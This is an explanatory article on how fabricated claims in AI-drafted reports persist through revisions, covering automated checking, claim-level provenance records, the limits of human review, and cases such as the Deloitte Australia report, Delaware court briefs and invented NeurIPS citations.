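GPT-5.3 scored 0.086 lower when it wrote last than when it wrote first, a difference that a change of model can't explain. Having LLaMA write last instead lowered the score by another 0.065. On these figures, working from earlier drafts accounts for a little over half of the fall, and the choice of final model accounts for the rest. Accuracy hardly changed when GPT-5.3 wrote last, so its drop to 0.769 is probably due more to LLaMA than to revision. This split is approximate, because the paper doesn't report how many runs each order had, and it gives a slightly different score for the original order here (0.263) than in the main experiment.

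A lower score also doesn't always mean fewer false claims. The scoring compares each claim with a list of reference facts and treats a claim with no close match as unsupported, so cutting a true but unusual detail can lower the score. Jamshidi and colleagues traced claims from each model to the next and classified 35% as corrected, 19% as weakened, 11% as deleted and 4% as overcorrected. A single model that answered from retrieved documents had a hallucination score of 0.352 and an accuracy of 0.815, both higher than the chain's.

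### Missing, copied and misread sources

Checking against evidence works best when an authoritative document covers every claim. Company filings and medical guidelines come close to this, but most reports contain claims that no available source covers. The cardiology system left such claims alone, while the system for company filings treated them as failures and searched again. In the clinic report, leaving them alone would keep the invented quotation, but deleting them would also remove true remarks recorded only in someone's interview notes.

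Sometimes the source exists but the search doesn't find the relevant part. In a four-week trial of Guo and colleagues' system, financial analysts found 27 errors it had missed. More than half involved calculated figures whose inputs were outside the passages the system had retrieved. Small differences are also hard to catch. In a separate test, the system detected only 71% of false values that were within 5% of the true value. If the survey gives 29%, the system would probably flag 43% but might miss 30%.

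A search can also return the fabricated claim itself. Suppose the clinic report goes online and two trade websites repeat its 43%. A later check will find three pages that give 43% and one survey that gives 29%. Huang points out that several retrieved pages may derive from one article, so they shouldn't be counted as separate confirmation. If one independent page triples the odds that a figure is right, three independent pages multiply the odds by 27, but three copies of the same page still only triple them. Pages that copied the figure from the model's report don't change the odds at all. Leaving the 43% out of the search question should help a little, because a search for "43% of clinics" favours pages that contain that number.

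Even a genuine and reliable source may not support the sentence that cites it. The register would support only the first half of "The region has 800 small clinics, and 43% of them use paper", but a citation at the end would appear to cover both halves. Citations to tables can also mislead. Guo and colleagues report that 23% of citations to table cells pointed to the wrong place when the software did not keep track of rows and columns as it divided up the filings. With that fixed, about 8% of the finished system's citations on one test still did not support their claims. They also warn that "supported" means only that a claim agrees with the retrieved source, which may itself be wrong.

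### Scores that improve when content disappears

Deleting a doubtful claim is much easier than correcting it and lowers the error rate as effectively, but it can also reduce the share of correct answers. Guo and colleagues tested a version of their system that removed claims that failed the check instead of rewriting them. On the main set of questions, the error rate stayed at 3.6%, but the share of correct answers fell from 75.1% to 70.2%. On a harder set, that share fell from 67.9% to 58.4%.

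Chain-of-Verification similarly improved precision but lost correct answers. With the draft hidden, the check removed 77% of the wrong names and 36% of the right ones. In the cardiology study, 18 of the distinct claims were absent from the guidelines but defensible according to another source, and the rewriting weakened 11 of them.

An evaluation of a revised draft, like one of a first draft, should therefore count supported claims as well as errors. Deleting a claim can still be right when a false statement would do more harm than a missing one, and Guo and colleagues offer deletion as an option for regulatory work.

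### A record for each claim

A check is wasted if the next revision loses its results. A provenance record of the kind described earlier would preserve them. For the clinic report, it might look like this before the repair:

| Claim | Evidence | Depends on | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The region has 800 small clinics | Official register | | Supported |
| 43% use paper | Clinic survey, which gives 29% | | Contradicted |
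| 344 use paper | | The 800 and the 43% | Recalculate |
| Some clinics lose referrals | Audit | | Supported |
| "We can't afford to change" | None found | | Unsupported |

A model revising the report would receive this table along with the draft. If it moved the sentence about referrals, it would also move the link to the audit.

Existing systems keep parts of such a record. For each passage of a filing, Guo and colleagues' system stores the document, section, page and type of content, and it can cite a single table cell. Analysts in the trial strongly preferred this to citations of whole paragraphs because they could check a figure in seconds instead of minutes. The trial had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether the analysts caught more errors. The cardiology system recorded a verdict, a passage and a reason for every claim, and linked each rewrite to the refuted claims that had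 prompted it. The researchers could not have found the 15 correct claims that the system spoiled without those links.

Evidence is mixed on whether source labels help the model itself. Huang describes a test of ASTUTE RAG, a system that labels which material came from a search and which came from the model's memory. The labels raised accuracy by 2.1 points on one set of questions and lowered it by 0.7 on another, for an overall gain of 0.6. That test covered only single answers, and there seems to be no published test of whether a claim-by-claim record reduces the number of false claims over several drafts of a report.

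Such a record is also hard to maintain, because software has to recognise a claim after its wording changes. When Masimov and colleagues grouped repeated claims, they never treated two claims with different numbers as the same. This rule separates 43% from 34%, but it has no second number to compare when a revision changes "43%" to "nearly half". Software that compares the two drafts afterwards may treat "nearly half" as a new claim with no history, so the model has to update the record as it rewrites the sentence.

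## Human review as a check

"A person has reviewed this report" can describe at least four tasks, ranging from a twenty-minute read to a day spent looking up every figure. In *reading for sense*, the reviewer reads the whole text and stops at anything implausible, contradictory or unclear. In *reading only the changes*, the reviewer reads only what software has marked as different from the previous draft. A reviewer can also check selected claims against their sources, or check every claim.

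The table shows how each task would affect three false claims in the clinic report: the invented 43%, the 344 calculated from it, and "clinics routinely lose referrals", which was originally "some clinics lose referrals".

| Task | 43% | 344 | "Routinely" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading for sense | Probably missed, because it is plausible | Probably missed, because the arithmetic is right | Probably missed |
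| Reading only the changes | Missed if its sentence hasn't changed | Visible, but looks right | Visible, and wrong according to the audit |
| Checking selected claims | Caught if selected | Caught if selected | Caught if selected |
| Checking every claim | Caught | Caught | Caught |

Even a full check of the claims on the page won't reveal that a revision has dropped a passage. A reviewer also can't look up a remark that a clinic manager supposedly made in an interview. They have to ask whoever wrote the draft for the interview notes, and cut the quotation if there are none.

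### Reading only the changes

When a report goes through many drafts, reviewing only the marked differences saves a lot of time. Suppose a reviewer does this and never makes a mistake, so that no derived or new error gets into the text. The identity for counting false claims then shrinks to

$$F_{\text{next}} = F_{\text{this}} - \text{removed}$$

The number of false claims can't rise, but it falls only when the model happens to cut or change one.

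In the clinic report, the comparison between the first two drafts shows that the manager's quotation was removed. The next comparison shows that "some" became "routinely", and the reviewer checks the audit and changes it back. Neither comparison shows the 43%, because its sentence hasn't changed since the first draft. The first draft had no earlier version to compare it with, so nobody has reviewed that sentence, and a reviewer who reads only the comparisons won't see it unless a later draft changes it.

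The executive summary is new in the fourth draft, so the 344 appears in the marked text. A reviewer who only redoes the calculation will approve it. One who asks where the 43% came from will find both errors, but only by looking beyond the marked text. If the summary repeats the 43%, the reviewer could catch it there.

An unchanged sentence can also become wrong because a fact it depends on has changed, as in Kruthof's test, and the comparison won't mark it.

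If the model rewrites every sentence, software that marks changes will mark nearly the whole report, and the reviewer has to reread all of it to find the few changes that affect its meaning.

Reading only the changes works much better if somebody has already checked one complete draft. The unchanged passages then contain only the errors that this first check missed.

### How well people spot invented facts

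Many people expect a fabrication to look bad. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) describes a survey in which 68% of participants said they had come across hallucinations. Of those, 58% named poor content quality as the main sign. They could only describe the hallucinations they had noticed, so the survey doesn't measure how many well-written ones they missed. One participant said, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected".

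Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, tested this with 560 people in the United States. They had three language models answer 54 general questions truthfully, with a minor falsehood, and with a major one. Each participant saw nine answers, three of each kind, and rated their accuracy from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). One group saw only the answers. A second group also saw Google's top three results for each question, and a third had to run a web search, with the query already typed in.

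| Search results | True answers | Minor falsehoods | Major falsehoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Shown beside the answer | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Found by the participant | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Without search results, people rated minor falsehoods only 0.32 points below the truth. Search results roughly doubled that gap, to 0.62 points when they appeared beside the answer and 0.74 when people searched for themselves. About nine in ten sets of results contained a correct answer, but people still rated minor falsehoods about 3.4 on average, which is on the "accurate" side of the scale.

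These averages don't give a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. An average of 3.4 could come from many people who were slightly unsure or from a minority who firmly rejected the answer. The ratings do suggest that search results didn't simply make people suspicious of everything, because true answers scored no lower when people saw search results than when they didn't.

Participants were also less confident when they rated minor falsehoods than when they rated true answers or major falsehoods, so a reviewer's uncertainty may be a useful reason to look something up. Participants who enjoy analytical thinking were more confident in all their ratings but were better only at spotting major falsehoods.

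Nahar and colleagues cite one of their earlier experiments, in which warnings helped people tell hallucinations from genuine content. *Industrialized Deception* (2026), which summarises a series of studies on AI-generated news, reports that greater suspicion did not make people more accurate. Both findings may be right. Suspicion prompts readers to look more closely, but without the survey they still can't tell whether a figure such as "43% of clinics" is fabricated.

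The same summary reports that people's ability to detect fakes fell by 10.2 percentage points as they judged more items, which is relevant to any plan to check a long report in one sitting. There seems to be no experiment on how a deadline affects the detection of fabricated facts, so this evidence on fatigue is the closest available.

A reviewer can't narrow the search for fabricated claims by guessing which passages a model wrote. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) collected 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people on whether news texts came from a person or a machine, and found no significant difference between their scores for the two. The study tested whether people recognise authorship, which is a different skill from noticing that a fact is wrong.

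### Experts who work from a draft

Doctors already use AI drafts to answer patients' messages, so they are a good test of expert review. In a study that Biro and colleagues published in April 2025, 20 primary care physicians handled 18 draft replies, four of which contained errors. The physicians missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* Each error was missed by 13 to 15 of the 20, according to the medical reference service epocrates, and Medical Economics reports that all but one of the physicians sent at least one reply containing an error.

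The last result is what we would expect from the first. If a doctor has a one-in-three chance of catching each error, independently of the others, the chance of catching all four is (1/3)^4, or about 1%.

Between 35% and 45% of the erroneous drafts went out without any edits, while 65% to 75% went out with the error still there, so in many cases the doctor edited the reply but left the mistake in. Three quarters of the doctors considered the drafts safe. Improving a text's wording can feel like checking it, and an editor who has reworked the clinic report's prose may also wrongly feel they have checked its facts.

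The miss rate doesn't measure how often doctors changed something correct. The sample was also small, and the drafts came from models that are now old. Better models would make fewer errors, but reviewers who rarely see an error may look less carefully for one.

*Automation bias* is psychologists' term for this tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured it in 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

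| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly after a wrong suggestion, although the images gave them the evidence they needed to disagree. But the suggestions were simulated, and rating an image takes more judgement than comparing 43% with the 29% in a survey. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent text makes automation bias worse, but found no study that tested this directly.

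The order of the suggestions also matters for reports. A reviewer who starts at the top of the clinic report, finds the 800 clinics in the official register and confirms a few other details has some reason to trust the next figure. But that reason is weak if the model got the easy facts right and made up the hard ones.

Some people rely on a draft because they think the task was safe. One participant in the survey on calibrated trust considered the risk low because they used a model only to shorten or rearrange text they had written themselves. Limiting a model to these edits makes invented statistics less likely, but the model can still remove hedges.

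An editor who reads four drafts of the clinic report will see the 43% at least four times. Psychologists have found that people tend to rate a statement as truer when they have seen it before, a tendency called the *illusory truth effect*. No study seems to have tested whether this happens to people who revise AI drafts. It probably does to some extent, though an editor whose job is to doubt the text differs from a volunteer who reads a list of statements. One precaution is to give the final check to someone who hasn't read the earlier drafts.

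### A report for the Australian government

In 2025, Deloitte Australia delivered a 237-page report on the automated penalties in Australia's welfare system, under a contract worth 440,000 Australian dollars. The report cited research that didn't exist and included an invented quotation from a federal court judgment.

People at both Deloitte and the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations looked at the text before publication. On 1 July, three days before the final version was due, someone at the department emailed Deloitte a schedule that gave the department a day for feedback and Deloitte a day to review edits and formatting. The email also listed "initial formatting issues with the footnotes and references", beginning with links that led nowhere. It doesn't show whether these links belonged to the invented references. A dead link can have many innocent causes, but a link in an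 invented reference would also be dead, and classing it as a formatting issue gives reviewers no reason to check whether the source exists.

The department published the report in July. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed a reference to a book by Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university. As Newsday (2025) reports, Rudge had never heard of the book, and its title was outside her field. Rudge found up to 20 errors and alerted the media. After a journalist's enquiry, a deputy secretary at the department asked Deloitte for an urgent explanation.

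Reading for sense worked for Rudge because he knew the supposed author's work. A reader without that knowledge would have seen a real professor's name and a plausible title.

The correction was also incomplete at first. According to HRD's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse*, Deloitte wrote to the department on 22 August that the problems were "limited to the footnotes and reference list only". The invented court quotation came to light later. Rudge considered it the most serious error, because the report was in effect an audit of whether the department was following the law.

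Deloitte's revised version, published in October, removed the quotation and disclosed the use of an OpenAI system. The department said the report's substance and recommendations hadn't changed. Deloitte refunded 97,587 dollars, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*. That is about 22% of the contract. The published accounts don't establish how many drafts the invented references passed through.

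### Court filings

In a Delaware case, a false claim survived a correction. On 22 January 2026, lawyers in a dispute over the advance payment of legal fees filed a brief that contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented statements of law. The other side identified them five days later. The next day, the lawyer who had signed the brief acknowledged using a generative AI tool to revise it and filed a corrected version.

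According to the judge's order of 1 July in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), the lawyer corrected the brief by removing the quotation marks around the false statements of law but kept the statements. For example, the corrected brief still cited a real case for the principle that people who manage a company's affairs almost always have financial interests aligned with it. That case concerns the use of company funds for personal benefit and does not state this principle.

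A reviewer who read only the changes between these two briefs would have seen quotation marks removed from words that no court had written. Each removal was correct, but the false propositions remained in the unchanged text.

Brinsa (2026) reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the signer left the citation check to a junior attorney and a paralegal. He neither verified the authorities nor rechecked the citations after their review, even though he chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. The firm required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 of its employees had completed training on AI ethics. In November, the court ordered him to pay $2,500 but relieved the firm of joint responsibility because of these safeguards.

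The same thing happened at Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the best-known firms on Wall Street, which apologised to a bankruptcy judge in April 2026 for a filing with invented and inaccurate citations. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the firm's lawyers hadn't followed its AI policies and that a secondary review also missed the errors. Again, the opposing lawyers found them. The Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court* puts the number of inaccuracies at about 42.

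A lack of time may have played a part in another Delaware case. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a local lawyer said he had received a brief at the last minute. He took responsibility for its errors anyway, and the judge fined only the other two lawyers.

Court cases can't show how often review fails, because successful reviews and unnoticed false citations leave no public trace. The cases are better evidence of how review fails, and both of the large firms nominally had a second check.

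### Conference papers

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a leading AI conference, sends every submission to several expert reviewers. GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 of the papers accepted in 2025 for references it couldn't find online or in academic databases. Its staff checked the flagged references and confirmed that 100 of them, in 53 papers, were invented. Each of those papers had been reviewed by three to five experts. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses the 100 references, and Fortune (2026) also reported the finding.

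Another audit suggests the problem is more common. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, estimate that about one in twenty NeurIPS papers from 2025 contains at least two references that are probably invented, whereas GPTZero's 53 papers are only about 1% of those it scanned. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because GPTZero published only cases its staff had confirmed and said it had found hundreds more. Russinovich and colleagues count likely cases, including real titles with a substantially wrong list of authors, and they found some in award-winning papers.

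Peer review may still remove some of these papers. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found that papers suspected of containing invented references were a larger share of submissions to computational linguistics conferences than of accepted papers. Reviewers may have noticed the references, or they may have rejected the papers for other faults, since people who don't check their references may be careless elsewhere too.

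A reference that a search can't find may still be real. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, İlter (2026) re-examined his earlier audit, which had reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers couldn't be traced. Of the 939 suspicious citations, 731 corresponded to entries in the original bibliographies, and 652 of those led to the cited work. None was invented. Most of the original figure came from errors in extracting references from PDF files. A new audit of 9,012 references found 13 fabricated ones, or 0.14%.

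An editor who deleted everything on the first list would have removed hundreds of genuine references and no fabricated ones. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) examined suspicious references in computing education research and also found that most were ordinary mistakes or valid variants, although 30 were fabricated.

Nine of the 13 invented references in İlter's task were *chimeric*, meaning they combined parts of real ones. An automatic comparison of authors flagged only two of those nine, and İlter found the other seven by reading the entries. Software can therefore do much of the searching, but a person still has to check both the references it flags and the ones it doesn't.

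### What checking costs

If the clinic report contains 120 claims and each takes an average of four minutes to check at its source, a full check takes eight hours. The time per claim varies widely, since a reviewer can confirm that a book exists in seconds but might need an hour to find a regional survey.

If the reviewer has less than three hours, they can check about 40 claims. Suppose six of the 120 are false. A random sample of 40 will contain two of them on average. The chance that a random sample of *n* claims misses all *K* false claims among *N* is

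$$P(\text{miss all}) = \binom{N-K}{n} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}$$

For six false claims, this is about 8%. If there is only one, the sample misses it two times in three.

Checking a random sample of claims is a reasonable way to find out whether a draft is bad, but it misses errors in the claims left unchecked. Since errors tend to cluster in some drafts, even one false claim in the sample is a good reason to check the whole draft.

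A reviewer can instead start with the claims most likely to be invented. Suppose 40 of the 120 claims are figures, quotations or references, and these include five of the six false ones.

| Method | Claims checked | Time | False claims found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every claim | 120 | 8 hours | 6 |
| Random sample | 40 | 2 hours 40 minutes | 2 on average |
| Figures, quotations and references first | 40 | 2 hours 40 minutes | 5 |

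The last row assumes that false claims concentrate in these 40. If they were spread evenly, this method would find two, like the random sample. Models often supply exact details they don't know, so some concentration is likely, but nobody seems to have measured it in ordinary reports. The method also misses errors in plain sentences, such as "Clinics routinely lose referrals".

A reviewer can partly make up for this by also checking ten of the other 80 claims, chosen at random, which takes another 40 minutes. If one of the ten is false, several of the remaining 70 could easily be false too.

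It also makes sense to start with the claims that other claims depend on. In the clinic report, the 344 and much of the argument for urgency depend on the 43%, so four minutes spent checking it are more useful than four minutes spent on a detail that appears once.

These calculations assume that every check gives the right answer. If a reviewer catches only 80% of the false claims they check, the full check finds about five of the six, and the reviewer will probably not know that one is left.

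Checking all 120 claims in each of four drafts would take 32 hours. Checking the whole first draft and then 15 changed claims in each revision would take 11 hours. Checking only the final draft takes eight hours and covers every claim that readers will see, but by then the author may have built the report around a false figure and will have to rewrite the argument as well as the number. For a short text that nobody will act on before it is finished, checking only the final draft is the better choice. For the clinic report, finding out early that the share was 29% would have been worth three extra hours.

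Automation can make part of this review much cheaper. Russinovich and colleagues report that checking whether references exist costs about four cents per paper. A reviewer still has to check whether each real source supports the sentence that cites it, a check that the corrected Delaware brief failed.

Checking can also use up the time the model saved. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between primary care physicians and their patients. The researchers conclude that doctors may spend longer editing AI drafts than writing the replies themselves. Similarly, if a report consists mainly of specific claims and each takes four minutes to verify, it may be quicker to write the report directly from the sources.

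### Reviewers with sources, time and a name

A defender of human review could say that in most of these cases nobody reviewed the facts. The peer reviewers were assessing research, and the lawyer who signed the Delaware brief trusted a check that he hadn't verified. On this view, review works when reviewers have the sources, enough time and responsibility for particular claims.

There is good evidence for the first condition. *For the record*, a review of speech technology in healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A clinician who reviews such a note usually took part in the consultation and knows what the patient said, though reviewers still found omissions hard to spot. The doctors who reviewed draft replies also had medical knowledge, but they missed two thirds of the errors. The two studies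 can't be compared directly because they differ in too many other ways. For example, misheard words often look odd, unlike errors in a fluent reply.

Sources help most when the reviewer doesn't have to hunt for them. The experiment by Nahar and colleagues also supports this, because search results roughly doubled the gap between people's ratings of the truth and of minor falsehoods. In the trial of a financial checking system described earlier, analysts could check a figure in seconds when the citation led to the exact table cell.

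The evidence on reviewers' time is more limited. In simulations covered by *For the record*, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note, which is manageable once but hard to repeat between appointments all day. Because detection falls under sustained exposure, an eight-hour check may work better if it is split into shorter sessions or between two people.

The best evidence that responsibility affects review comes from opposing lawyers. In both the Delaware case and the Sullivan & Cromwell case, they found false citations that the firms' own reviewers had missed. Both sides had access to the same case law, but the opposing lawyers had a strong reason to look up each citation and no reason to trust the draft. This evidence comes from only a few cases, and nobody seems to have run a trial comparing reviewers given specific claims to check with reviewers given the whole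 document.

A general duty to review is not enough, because it makes a lawyer responsible for errors without ensuring that anyone opens the cited case. The Delaware firm had a written policy, trained staff and two people assigned to the citations, and the signer remained responsible throughout. Will writes that the duty to make a reasonable inquiry is "nondelegable", so a lawyer can't meet it by relying on a paralegal, "much less on an artificial intelligence program".

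One way to do that is to add two columns to the claim-by-claim record from the previous section, one for the person who checked each claim and one for the source passage that supports it. The second column matters more, because anyone can initial a claim they haven't checked, but copying out the supporting passage means finding it first. When a revision changes a claim, its row goes back to "unchecked". Reviewers can then read only the changes in later drafts, knowing that someone has checked the rest.

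It may also help to give reviewers a question, such as "What share of the region's small clinics use a paper appointment book?", and have them look up the answer before they see the draft's figure. Models repeated fewer of their own errors when the draft was hidden, and the radiologists' results give some reason to expect the same of people. This takes longer than checking the draft's figure against the source, so it is probably worth doing only for figures that the report's conclusions depend on.
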